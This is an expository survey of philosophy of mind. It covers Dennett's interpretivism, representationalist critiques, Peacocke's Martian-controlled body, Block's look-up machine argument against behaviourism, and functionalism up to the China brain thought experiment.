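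Dennett thinks that explanation should run "from outer to inner". People discovered long ago that they could predict one another by ascribing beliefs, and scientists now want a theory of the brain that accounts for this success. These ascriptions guide their search, because they can take the intentional stance towards parts of the brain as well as the whole person. Dennett imagines a woman called Eve who reports having suddenly realised that she was not alone in the house. Researchers might have identified a part of her brain that raises an alarm when it detects another person. Activity there at the time would support her report, while hidden-camera footage of her humming contentedly throughout would count against it. The two kinds of evidence have the same standing, and Dennett compares them to a shopping list on paper and a shopping list in the brain. But he does not expect the brain to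 contain a separate item for each belief that we ascribe.

Dennett uses an imagined pair, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, to consider which differences inside the head matter to the mind. They laugh at the same jokes, although their brains use potassium slightly differently. Nobody would ascribe different beliefs to them because of that. Now suppose that one recognises faces by checking off features and the other by matching the whole pattern. Normally this would show up in experiments, because one would recognise faces that the other could not, and they would then differ in some of their beliefs. But if the two methods gave the same results under all experimental conditions, Dennett would call the difference physiological, not psychological. He adds that where we draw this line is not very important. A defender of psychologism can accept this verdict about faces, but not the general principle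 that an inner difference matters to psychology only if it could affect behaviour.

Schwitzgebel requires even less of a believer's internal workings. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, he is willing to identify believing with an underlying state, but only if that state goes with the right dispositions wherever our laws of nature hold. He objects that requiring stored representations means assuming too much about how the mind is organised, on the basis of what he calls "a cartoon sketch of the mind".

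### Rey's charge of superficialism

Georges Rey, who shares Jerry Fodor's view that we think in an inner language, called Dennett's position "superficialism". In *Get Real*, Dennett accepted the label and accused Rey of "hysterical realism". Their dispute about consciousness was part of a more general disagreement about whether everyday mental words name things with a hidden nature that scientists could discover. Putnam had treated "polio" as such a word. Rey thinks mental words are good candidates for the same treatment, and that a future science might settle questions about the mind that now look unanswerable.

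Dennett replies that this works only if the word already refers to a natural kind, as "water" does, and not to something like dust, which has no hidden nature to discover. He imagines a people who talk about "fatigues" as if they were things, saying that too many of them spoil your aim and wondering where they go when you sleep. A visiting scientist could explain why muscles tire, but it would be pointless for her to search the body for the real fatigues. Or suppose scientists found that our brains compose during the day the stories that we tell the next morning as dreams. We could then say either that dreams are not experiences or that there are no dreams. Dennett thinks that we would have to decide which description would cause the least misunderstanding, and that no further discovery could settle it.

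He also argues that knowing the hidden nature shared by a word's examples would not always settle how to apply the word. Every living thing that people had called "alive" was based on carbon, but it would be odd to conclude that they had always meant carbon-based life and would be wrong to call a Martian with a different chemistry alive. Their examples belonged to both a narrow natural kind and a wider one, and nothing in their use of the word picked out the narrow one.

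The same point applies to belief. The believers we know all have brains, but this does not show that only brains can have beliefs. Dennett's argument is therefore a good defence against chauvinism. But it does not show that belief is the widest kind, which would include anything with the right pattern of behaviour. Belief might be an intermediate kind, defined by an inner organisation that humans and Martians share and some other things lack. Dennett says that he and Rey differ partly in how they read the empirical facts, so evidence from psychology matters here.

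### Experiments on stored beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this evidence favours representationalism, the view that to have a belief is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation. In their version, the representations have parts arranged rather like the words of a sentence, and the mind stores them as literally as a computer does. They hold that we learn from cognitive science, not common sense, which relation makes a representation a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat representationalism and interpretivism as two of the most prominent traditions to consult about whether language models have beliefs.

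One example is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants did a pointless task, turning knobs a quarter-turn at a time until the knobs were back where they started. The experimenters then paid them either $20 or $1 to tell people waiting to take part that the study was fun. Participants paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. If rewards simply strengthened attitudes, the result should have been the opposite.

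Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain it as a conflict between beliefs. In 1959, twenty dollars was a good reason to tell a small lie, but one dollar was not. The participants paid one dollar seemed to have lied for nothing, which clashed with their belief that they were good people. The clash made them uncomfortable, and they relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which meant they had not lied. On this explanation, beliefs are inner states that act on one another according to laws that common sense would not predict.

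Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues on unconscious inference. Participants saw a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". They were then quicker to process an 8 if a 3 had appeared first, too briefly for them to notice, but an 8 shown in this way did not make them quicker to process a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this to show that the mind applies a rule of logic to representations because of their form. The rule allows us to infer the second half of a conditional from the first, but not the first from the second. They doubt that a disposition has parts to which such a rule could apply.

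Dispositionalists, who think that believing is having certain dispositions, can accept both results. They can agree that people have those dispositions because of representations in their heads, and can treat the experiments as discoveries about the mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations provide the whole explanation, we should say that beliefs are relations to representations, since our view of what something is should follow the best explanation of what it does.

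Schwitzgebel answers that representationalists cannot tell us which representations matter. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127, but it is unclear whether she has stored each of these separately. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experimenters could find out, because inferring something should usually take longer than retrieving it. In their view, only what she has stored is literally a belief. They explain the mother's divided state by supposing that she has stored two contradictory beliefs in separate places. They admit that any version of their theory that fits the evidence "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". This is a real objection if we want to know what we mean when we say that someone believes something, but a weaker one if we want to know which inner states explain what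 people do.

Festinger and Carlsmith's evidence that beliefs had changed was people's ratings, which are a form of behaviour. An interpreter could ascribe the new belief from those ratings without a theory of how beliefs are stored, though she could not explain why the belief had changed. The experiments also tested only human beings. If we paid Martians a dollar to praise a dull task and they still found it dull, we would hardly conclude that they had no beliefs. The results are therefore good evidence about how human beliefs work, but weaker evidence about what every believer must have inside.

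### Peacocke's puppet

To refute interpretivism, one would need something that we could interpret perfectly well but that had no beliefs. Christopher Peacocke imagined a candidate, The Body, in *Sense and Content* (1983). It is a human body without a brain, and radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars. The Martians have given the computer a vast but finite number of conditionals, which specify what a typical human would do given each possible past history and present stimulation. The Body therefore behaves just as a person would in any circumstances. Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs or desires and is only a "Martian marionette".

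He denies that The Body thinks on the functionalist ground that nothing in it or in the computer is related in the way common sense takes belief, experience, memory and intention to be. He does not object to the remote control, since, as Cameron points out, he accepts that a person whose brain was elsewhere and connected to the body by radio would think.

Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable, but adds that interpretivism could survive it. We could tell the interpreter about any facts inside the head that would rule out belief, and she would then ascribe no beliefs to The Body. Interpretivists could still hold that an ideal interpreter's judgement matches the truth, but they would have to give up the claim that behaviour is enough, and so by Block's standard would have accepted psychologism.

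Byrne thinks it is dangerous to make the Martians essential to the example. If The Body lacked beliefs because thinking beings controlled it, the interpreter would have to know whether the Martians think. They might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, so she could never finish checking. He therefore removes the Martians. He says that shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it in The Body's skull should make no difference to our considered opinion of its mental life.

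Some interpretivists who want to keep behaviour as the test reply that The Body has the wrong history. Davidson thought that if lightning struck a swamp and by chance created an exact replica of him, the replica would have no thoughts, because it would never have encountered the things it seemed to talk about. If the Martians have never visited Earth, perhaps the same is true of The Body. Cameron answers that we can change the story so that The Body starts life as a baby and appears to learn about the world as it grows, with the computer controlling it throughout. It would then have encountered the things it talks about, but anyone who shared Peacocke's intuition would probably still think it mindless.

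In a 2009 paper that Cameron quotes, Dennett himself replies that The Body does think. If the computer controls only this body, then The Body is a person whose silicon brain is in an unusual place. If the computer coordinates several bodies, the program itself is the thinker, and the apparent beliefs of separate people are part of its act. Cameron agrees that The Body thinks but finds this reply inadequate, because Dennett discusses where the computer is and how many bodies it controls, but not how it produces the behaviour.

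Byrne's smaller computer makes that omission harder to excuse. The computer is inside the skull, so there is no radio link and nobody on Mars controlling The Body. Anyone who still thinks The Body is mindless must hold that a store of conditionals is the wrong way to produce behaviour, which is the claim Block designed his look-up machine to support.

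## Block's look-up machine and the case for internal processes

The machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is little more than a store of prewritten replies and a device for searching it. It has no human body and converses by typing, so we learn only what it types and how it finds its replies.

Block had already sketched a version of the look-up machine in 1978, in *Troubles with Functionalism*. Stephen White had the same idea independently in 1982, and the nickname "Blockhead" comes from a 1993 work by Frank Jackson. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) traces the idea back to 1956, when the computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned such a program in passing. That year McCarthy and Claude Shannon also wrote that a definition of thinking that covers machines must take account of how the machine arrives at its responses.

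### How the machine works

People can type only so fast and a keyboard has only so many keys, so the number of different strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large team of programmers with a very large grant going through all these strings and keeping the ones that read as a conversation in which at least one party always makes sense. They can be flexible about what makes sense. For example, nonsense is a sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense".

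When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It always finds one, because the programmers have stored every sensible conversation.

In a second version, the programmers write just one reply to each remark that the interrogator might make at each point, and arrange the replies as a tree. They will probably find it easier to be convincing if they have a definite person in mind. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to the keyboard and asked her to answer silly questions for a while. Suppose the interrogator can choose from only three remarks and the conversation lasts two turns. The programmers might then fill in the tree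 like this:

| First remark | Reply | Reply if the next remark is "Hello" | Reply if it is "Why?" | Reply if it is "Are you tired?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | "Hello, dear. My nephew put me up to this." | "You've said that already." | "He says it's for science." | "No, I've only just sat down." |
| "Why?" | "Why what, dear?" | "Hello. You do start in the middle." | "I can't help if you won't explain." | "No, just puzzled." |
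| "Are you tired?" | "A little. It was a long drive." | "Most people say that first." | "My nephew got lost twice." | "I've just told you I am." |

There are three replies for the first turn and nine for the second, so twelve stored replies cover every possible conversation. With n possible remarks and k turns, the programmers would need n + n² + … + nᵏ replies. The tree saves space because storing the nine two-turn conversations separately would take eighteen replies, with each opening reply repeated three times.

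The machine gives three different answers when the judge's second remark is "Why?", each suited to what came before. It only follows the branch that the earlier remarks have selected, where a programmer has already worked out what "Why?" would mean, but it seems to remember the conversation and understand the question. ELIZA used the same few rules for every conversation, so an unexpected remark could expose it. The look-up machine avoids this problem because it has a separate entry for every remark at every point. In Block's later chapter, where the aunt is called Bubbles, the machine answers "Explain general relativity" with "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge then types gibberish, it says that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

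McDermott adds that the machine would also have to imitate the timing of Aunt Bertha's replies, which Block left out. She would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both at the same speed would show that it was a machine. The programmers would have to store a time for each character as well as the reply. News might also seem to be a problem, since a machine finished last year could not discuss this week's events. Block replies that one can be intelligent without following the news. The programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, or they could keep updating the machine.

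If the programmers do their job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types. The neo-Turing Test conception identifies intelligence with this capacity, so on that conception the machine is intelligent. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

The machine itself has the capacity to reply sensibly, because the programmers never hear the interrogator and everything they contribute is in the machine before the conversation starts. Block compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person at the other end hears the questions and answers them. In that case the capacity to answer is the person's and not the radio's. Jones, with his two chessboards, is also only a relay, and we could expose him by giving him a single opponent, but there is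 no similar way to expose the machine during its hour.

### From conversation to a whole robot

A behaviourist could answer that conversation is only a small part of what intelligent beings do, so Block extends the example to a robot that acts in every situation as a person would. The programmers can list what someone might type because the possibilities are finite. For the robot, Block has to show that what someone might see, hear and feel is finite too.

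He first gives an empirical reason. He imagines a surface over all your sense organs that rounds off every stimulus, so that a value of 0.111… becomes 0.11. Block thinks we know enough about the senses to say that fine enough rounding would make no difference to your brain or behaviour. There would then be only a finite number of stimuli to consider in any finite period. He had heard that something similar holds for all physical systems, because none can amplify its inputs without limit, but he says he does not know enough physics to pursue this.

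He relies more on a conceptual argument. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If they were like us in every other way, nobody would take their eyes as a reason to deny that they were intelligent. A grid of nine dots can show only 2⁹, or 512, different pictures, so there are only 512², or 262,144, possible sequences of two pictures. Eyes like ours would need far larger grids, but the number of possible sequences over any given length of time would still be finite. If the same is true of the other senses and of possible movements, programmers could in principle list every sequence of stimuli and choose a response to each.

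The film-camera eyes show only that a look-up robot could match these Martians. Block needs the claim about rounding to show that one could match us. But the Martians are enough, because psychologism requires only one possible pair of systems that behave alike and differ in intelligence.

McDermott finds the robot harder to conceive of than the typing machine. Its programmers would have to know which sequences of stimuli could occur, which depends on the physics of everything nearby and on what other people might do. If they instead listed every mathematically possible sequence, nearly all the sequences would be like static on a screen. It seems Block could reply that these useless entries do no harm, but the programmers would still need some idea of how a person would respond to them.

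### The argument and its two conclusions

Block draws two conclusions from the machine, and the second needs more support than the first. His argument that the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence has three premises:

1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is correct, anything that has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks must be intelligent.
2. The look-up machine is possible, and it has this capacity.
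3. The look-up machine is not intelligent.

If these premises are true, the neo-Turing Test conception is false. A defender of the conception can deny the second premise, perhaps because the machine would be too large to build or because its conversations have to end. A defender can instead deny the third, as McDermott in effect does by arguing that nobody has shown the machine to be mindless.

The other conclusion is psychologism itself, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. This needs two further premises:

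4. Another possible system matches the machine in everything it does and would do, and that system is intelligent.
5. The two differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

Block admits that his first description of the machine does not establish the fourth premise. The machine's replies are sensible, but they need not match those of any real person. He therefore supposes that the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. She and the machine would then give the same answers to the same remarks, but only she would be thinking.

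The fifth premise does not follow from the others. Someone could agree that the machine has no thoughts but attribute this to a lack of consciousness, living tissue, or the right sort of history. Block deals with history in a footnote, where he imagines a cosmic accident producing an exact copy of the machine without any programmers. The copy's replies would not come from anyone's intelligence, but he thinks it would be just as unintelligent as the original, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". So the machine's lack of intelligence cannot be due to other people having thought of its replies. The programmers' role explains why the original's conversation misleads us, while chance explains why the copy's does.

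Block does not argue separately against the suggestions about consciousness and living tissue. In another footnote, he says that he meant most of his replies to early objections to trace our intuition to the machine's extremely simple processing. We reach our verdict after hearing only how the machine finds its replies, without asking what it is made of, and this helps his case. But a critic who thinks that all thought is conscious could say that we infer from the simple processing that the machine is not conscious. On her view, premise three would be true, but premise five would give at best part of the explanation.

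If both conclusions are correct, they are evidence against other views besides behaviourism. In his later chapter, Block points out that many philosophers who reject behaviourism, including Davidson, still hold that there can be no mental difference without a behavioural difference. One can believe this without defining belief or intelligence in terms of behaviour. Aunt Bertha and the machine would still be a counterexample, since they differ in mind but not in behaviour.

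### Why this is not chauvinism

Block argues that the processing matters, but he uses his machine only to rule out one kind of processing. He does not require processing like ours, so he can still say that the Martians think.

Two systems can differ internally without either being defective. In his later chapter, Block describes two devices that multiply numbers written in decimal notation. One converts them to binary, multiplies them and converts the answer back, while the other works in decimal throughout. They reach the same answers by different computations, but nobody would conclude that only one of them really multiplies. Humans and Martians are supposed to differ in this way. Block objects to the look-up machine because the way it processes information is unintelligent, and he would object even if humans had never existed.

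This shows that psychologism is not itself chauvinist, though people can still apply it in a chauvinist way. Someone who accepts that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence may reject other kinds merely because they are unfamiliar, and the doctrine does not specify which other kinds, if any, should be rejected.

### Three objections

Block says that the look-up machine displays only its programmers' intelligence. When it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that very pun as a response to that very conversation, and the others might praise their colleague for it. Block does not rely on a general principle that would deny intelligence to every artificial system because people designed it. If we ever build an intelligent machine, he argues, we will probably do it by giving it ways of learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it then shows will be its own. Similarly,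 our intelligence would still be ours if our parents had produced it by enormously skilful effort.

*Troubles with Functionalism* argues that if something winces and screams because people designed it to behave as we do, the best explanation of its screams is the design, not pain. This gives us a reason to discount much impressive behaviour as evidence of a mind, but it doesn't show that the thing has no mind. The machine that arose by accident has no designer, so if it is mindless, that must be because of how it works now.

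Another objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent". We normally call something intelligent because of what it can do, and he has added a condition about what goes on inside it. Block replies that our ordinary concept already allows performances to mislead, as the story of Jones shows. He also appeals to Putnam's view of words for natural kinds, such as "tiger", which resembles Putnam's treatment of "polio". On this view, something can show all the usual signs and still belong to a different scientific kind. If "intelligence" works this way, someone can say that the machine meets all the usual criteria but is not intelligent without giving the word a new meaning.

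However, the appeal to natural kinds might exclude the Martians again, if only things of the same scientific kind as us are intelligent. Block imagines a critic who raises this worry. The critic says that perhaps a system that works very differently from us lacks what we call intelligence, but then we lack what it calls "shmintelligence", and asks who is to say that ours is better. Block answers that a difference from human processing does not by itself show that a system lacks intelligence, and that it depends on what the difference is.

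In his later chapter, Block makes the comparison with natural kinds easier to accept by distinguishing structural kinds, such as water, from functional kinds, such as mousetraps and genes. He says that intelligence is no doubt functional. Water has to be H₂O, but if there are Martians, their genes may not be made of DNA. Investigators can still make discoveries about a functional kind. Mendelian geneticists studied what genes do without knowing which molecules did it. Similarly, psychologists might discover what goes on in solving a problem or making a plan, and find that a machine that seemed to do these things did not. A behaviourist could accept all this and say that the relevant function is just giving sensible replies. Block would then have to rely on the look-up machine example to show that it is not.

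One objection is that human beings, Block included, might turn out to work like his machine. Block admits he is not sure what he would say then. One possible answer is that "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing human beings do. In that case, if someone convinced him that we all look up our replies, he would have to agree that the machine is intelligent. He does not think this undermines his claim that the machine is not intelligent. He compares himself to an atheist, who can admit that he would have to say God existed if he himself turned out to be God, and still remain an atheist. Block had made the same comparison in *Troubles with Functionalism*, when he considered what he should conclude about his own experiences if X-rays showed that his head was full of trained fleas.

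On this answer, Block's verdict on the machine depends on the empirical claim that we don't work as it does. He thinks the objector cannot seriously doubt this. For you to work that way, somebody would long ago have had to record everything that anyone has ever said to you, and your replies, and put the recording in your brain. Psychologists' experiments on how people process information are crude, but he says they are overwhelming evidence against the idea.

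Block makes a stronger claim in a footnote. There are limits to what a name can turn out to refer to. Moses, for example, might have been an Egyptian fig merchant who spread tall tales about himself, but he could hardly have been a brick. The word "intelligence" may have similar limits, and Block would argue that they exclude a string-searching machine, whatever kind of processing human beings do. If so, and we turned out to be such machines, we would have to conclude that none of us was intelligent.

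That is hard to accept, because we each seem to know that we are thinking without knowing anything about the mechanism. The objection therefore has some force against the firmer line, but much less against the first answer, which holds that the word refers to human processing and that human beings are not in fact look-up machines.

### The missing "richness"

Block says that the machine's processing lacks the kind of "richness" that intelligence requires, and that this richness perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more, but he thinks he doesn't have to. We could reject a definition of life because it implied that paper clips were alive, even without a detailed account of what life is.

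The comparison supports Block's first conclusion, because we need to know only that the machine is unintelligent to refute a definition that counts it as intelligent. Psychologism also holds that the machine's processing is what makes it unintelligent, and "richness" barely describes what that processing lacks. People who agree that the look-up machine is too simple could still disagree about every other artificial system. The word also doesn't explain what makes the processing itself intelligent, which was Ryle's question.

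Block's later chapter contains the beginnings of a reply to Ryle. It describes a program that multiplies although none of its parts can multiply. To multiply 4 by 3, the program puts 0 in an answer register and 3 in a counter register. It checks whether the counter is at 0. If not, it subtracts 1 from the counter, adds 4 to the answer and checks again. After three rounds the counter is at 0 and the answer is 12. The program's parts can add, subtract 1 and check for zero, and these abilities can be explained in terms of simpler parts.

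According to Block, cognitive scientists hope to explain intelligence in the same way. They break an intelligent capacity down into a network of less intelligent ones, then break those down further, until they reach parts that are completely mechanical. Ryle's regress ends there because these basic parts don't have to be intelligent. Only their inputs and outputs matter. Block says one of them could run on electricity or on hungry mice and a cat, as long as it always gave the right output. He calls these basic parts the only computational devices for which behaviourism is true.

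The look-up machine's steps are mechanical, but on this account ours are too at the lowest level, so that cannot be what disqualifies it. It seems to lack all the processes between such steps and a reply. When Aunt Bertha answers "Why?", she recognises a word, works out what it refers to, remembers something about her nephew and decides what to say. She can use each of these capacities in other conversations. The machine finds the entry that matches what the interrogator has typed and types the next one. Reading richness as having such capacities would explain why Block mentions learning and problem solving, though he does not define it that way.

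In the late 1990s, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed, as McDermott reports it, that a program taking the Turing test should also have to be of reasonable size, so that it must compress information about the world. The look-up machine compresses very little. It needs a separate branch for each name it can handle, such as Pradeep, Fred or Michio, where an ordinary program would store the name and use one rule. The requirement gives "richness" a measurable sense. Compactness is not enough without good behaviour, since ELIZA needed only two hundred lines. We also learn more from a size limit about what a mindless program could not do than about what goes on in a mind.

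### Machines that compute a person

Dennett's condition that an intelligent system must not rely on an exponentially growing search was also meant to exclude the look-up machine. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, had said that the task of intelligence is to prevent this kind of growth. If each extra step in a problem multiplies the work by ten, three extra steps multiply it by a thousand.

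Block thought this condition was ambiguous. If a system only has to put off the combinatorial explosion long enough to finish a conversation, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, because our own methods may also work only on problems that are short enough. He also thought the condition was ad hoc, and that someone would soon find another counterexample it did not exclude. To support this, he described three devices that do not look up replies.

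The first machine computes the movements of every elementary particle in your body. It starts with their positions, velocities and charges at one moment and calculates what happens to them when something affects your senses, assuming Newtonian physics for simplicity. In a typed conversation, it calculates how the light from the screen would make your fingers move. It could also control a robot that behaved exactly as you would. The machine would not have to grow with the length of the conversation, because it would keep solving the same equations. If it could simulate you for an hour, it might be able to simulate you for a decade. Block thinks that when it typed your philosophical remarks, it would be computing the paths of particles to mimic your doing philosophy, rather than doing philosophy itself.

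The second device does the same with your neurons. The third uses a psychological theory from the distant future to compute the changes in your psychological mechanisms. When someone speaks to it, it turns the sounds into a description, uses its description of your mind to deduce what you would do, and makes a robot body do it. Block asks us to replace the computer with a tiny man who reads only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the man receives a description of the sounds, deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and causes the robot to make it. He understands neither the question nor the answer. Block thinks that the robot simulates your thoughts without having them, and he sees no reason to change his mind when the computer replaces the man.

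Block claims only that the three devices are "arguably" unintelligent, and he grants that intuitions about little people in heads are too easy to manipulate to settle the matter alone. The reason he gives for denying that the third device thinks is that its states do not cause one another in the way that ours do. *Troubles with Functionalism* distinguishes between weak and strong simulation. A weak simulation of you gives the same outputs as you for the same inputs, while a strong simulation also gets from the inputs to the outputs by the same combination of processes. The look-up machine is clearly only a weak simulation.

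The device that calculates what your neurons would do is a harder case for Block. Suppose it has a separate state for each neuron, and one state changes another whenever the first neuron would have affected the second. Its states then seem to be related much as your brain states are, which by Block's own standard counts in favour of its thinking. He would have to say either that calculating with descriptions can never reproduce the right causal relations, or that whether it does depends on how the device calculates. His short sketch does not settle which.

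If Block is right about even the first device, it is harder to say what mindless imitators have in common. The look-up machine, taken alone, suggests that they all apply very simple processes to enormous memories, but the particle simulator needs no stock of replies and does a vast amount of calculation. Block therefore doubts that any interesting kind of processing is common to all the unintelligent systems that could pass the Turing test, just as he doubts that one kind is common to all intelligent beings. Someone who accepts psychologism could recognise the look-up machine as mindless without having a general rule for identifying other mindless machines.

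## Functionalism and the charge that it is too liberal

Functionalists say more definitely than Block what a mindless imitator lacks. They hold that a thinker needs internal states that cause one another in the right way, and most deny that a search through stored replies involves such states. But three years before Block published his argument against behaviourism, he had argued that this requirement, like the behaviourist's, is too easy to meet. *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a system whose internal states are related to one another exactly as yours are, but which seems to have no mind, or at least no feelings.

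### Why functionalists gave up behaviour and brain states

Since no mental state is expressed by only one kind of behaviour, a behaviourist might pair each state with a list of behaviours, any of which could express it. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, answer that almost any behaviour can express almost any mental state in the right circumstances, so the same act could appear on several lists. If shouting is on the lists for both anger and pain, the theory implies that anyone who shouts is both angry and in pain, although people often shout for only one of these reasons. Functionalists avoid the problem because they distinguish mental states by their relations to one another as well as by their effects on behaviour, so two states could differ even if neither was ever expressed in behaviour.

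The other older theory identifies each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Block and Fodor give three reasons to expect this to be false. People who suffer brain damage early in life can develop language in a different part of the brain from most people. Evolution often gives unrelated species similar solutions to the same problem, so a distant species might share some of our psychology without sharing our physiology. And someone could probably build a machine that resembled an animal psychologically but not physically. *Putnam on identity theory* quotes a passage in which Putnam says the brain-state theory collapses if a mammal and an octopus can share even one psychological state that has a different physical basis in each.

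*Troubles with Functionalism* argues that it is very hard to think of any physical property that belongs to everything that could play the role of pain, and to nothing else. This is easily confused with the claim that a mental state cannot be physical if things made of different materials can have it. That reasoning fails for temperature, which wood and metal can share and which is still a physical property, since both materials contain molecules that move with a certain average energy.

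### A machine that wants a dime

Early functionalists took their idea of a role from the theory of computing. A machine table gives a machine's output and next state for each combination of current state and input. Block's example is a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Input | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
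|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing and goes to S2 | Gives a Coke and goes to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke and stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, and goes to S1 |

In S1 the machine needs ten cents to dispense a Coke, and in S2 it has already received five. A nickel therefore produces a Coke in S2 but nothing in S1. The table specifies nothing else about the two states, which could be positions of a lever or patterns of current in a circuit, as long as they lead to each other and to the right outputs. Block gives a crude picture of functionalism by calling S1 the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel. No functionalist thinks a vending machine wants anything, but some thought that a far larger table describes you, and that each of your mental states is one of the states in it.

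A system needs more than a suitable history to count as following a machine table. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, imagines shouting "one" at a bucket of water twice. We could label the bucket's condition at the first shout S1 and at the second S2, treat the heat it gives off as its output, and claim that it tracks whether the number of ones shouted is odd or even. But the bucket does not follow the table, because the table also specifies what would have happened if we had shouted something else, and the bucket would not have produced the corresponding output. So functionalists do not have to attribute a mind wherever someone can match a list of events to a list of states.

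This simple version fits people poorly, because a machine is in only one state of its table at a time, while a person can be hungry, believe that it is Tuesday and want to go home all at once. The number of things a person could believe is also unlimited. Block notes that a plain list of states would leave out the connection between believing that John loves Mary and believing that Mary loves John.

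### Defining pain without mentioning it

David Lewis had a more flexible method, adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It starts with a theory of how mental states interact with one another, with inputs and with outputs. Block illustrates it with a small theory of pain in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry makes them wrinkle their brows.

To turn this into a definition, we replace each mental word with a variable and say that there are states related in the way the theory describes:

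x is in pain ↔ ∃F₁∃F₂ (skin damage causes F₁ & F₁ causes "ouch" & F₁ causes F₂ & F₂ causes brow wrinkling & x has F₁)

In words, to be in pain is to have a state that skin damage causes, and that causes both an "ouch" and another state, which in turn causes a wrinkled brow. The definition contains the words for inputs and outputs, but not "pain" or "worry". A fuller theory works in the same way. If T is a theory with n mental terms, and "pain" is the seventeenth of them, then:

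x is in pain ↔ ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ, I₁ … Iₖ, O₁ … Oₘ) & x has F₁₇]

Here the I's are inputs and the O's are outputs. Functionalists define all the mental terms together, by their places in one pattern, so the definition of pain can allow for the effects of worry without assuming that we already understand worry. This is how they answer the objection that a behaviourist cannot define one mental state without mentioning others.

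The little theory is far too simple. Block points out that a machine could have artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states that cause each other in the required way, yet feel nothing. The original theory was not true of such a machine because it used the word "pain", but the machine satisfies the definition once we replace that word with a variable. Functionalists have to claim that nothing could have all the relations in a rich enough theory without being in pain, which Block calls their "bold hypothesis".

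### Common sense or science

Functionalists disagree about where the theory should come from. Common-sense functionalists, among whom Block counts Lewis, David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker, take it from what everyone knows about the mind. Lewis wanted to include only platitudes that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Psychofunctionalists, such as Jerry Fodor, Putnam and Gilbert Harman, take it from scientific psychology, which might include memory stores and comparison processes that no ordinary person has heard of. Two systems that match in everything psychofunctionalists care about also match in everything common-sense functionalists care about, and systems that match in the latter behave alike, but neither implication holds in reverse.

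The choice also affects what counts as an input or an output. Common-sense functionalists have to use things anyone can observe, such as nearby objects and limb movements, while psychofunctionalists can use nerve signals. Block imagines a future in which people have their brains removed for cleaning, and radio links connect each brain to its body while the owner goes about her business. If an accident destroys her body in the meantime, her brain may go on thinking, but nothing it does will fit the platitudes about how people in various states of mind behave. A psychofunctionalist can say the brain still has the right inputs and outputs, because these are nerve signals.

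Shoemaker suggested that a common-sense functionalist could credit the brain with a mind because, without changing its internal structure, we could put it into a normal body where its states would play their usual roles. Block found this promising but replied that only scientists could tell us which changes would leave the brain's structure intact, so Shoemaker had in effect moved to psychofunctionalism.

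Platitudes also do not cover every mental state. Tannin gives wine a taste that drinkers recognise at once, but few people know what causes the taste or what effects it has. If there are two such tastes about which there are no platitudes, a definition built from platitudes cannot distinguish them. Some platitudes are false. Lewis allowed for this by requiring only that most of them hold, but Block thought this might make it even harder to distinguish similar states.

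These are reasons to prefer the scientific theory, although a definition built on human psychology may exclude minds unlike ours. Block's best-known objection is that common-sense functionalists, and perhaps psychofunctionalists too, use definitions that include things without minds.

### Little men and the people of China

In one thought experiment, a body looks like yours on the outside but has a hollow head with a crowd of little men living in it. The nerves from the sense organs lead to a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that move the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter for the current state of the system. Each man carries out one entry in a machine table that describes you. For example, when the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. He rarely has anything to do, and he doesn't need to understand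 anything about you. But if all the men do their jobs, the whole system goes from state to state just as you do.

Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, whom he chose because there were a billion of them. The government gives everyone a two-way radio that connects them to the artificial body, and satellites display the letter where the whole country can see it. Together, the people act as the body's brain for an hour. Philosophers often call this example the China brain or the nation of China.

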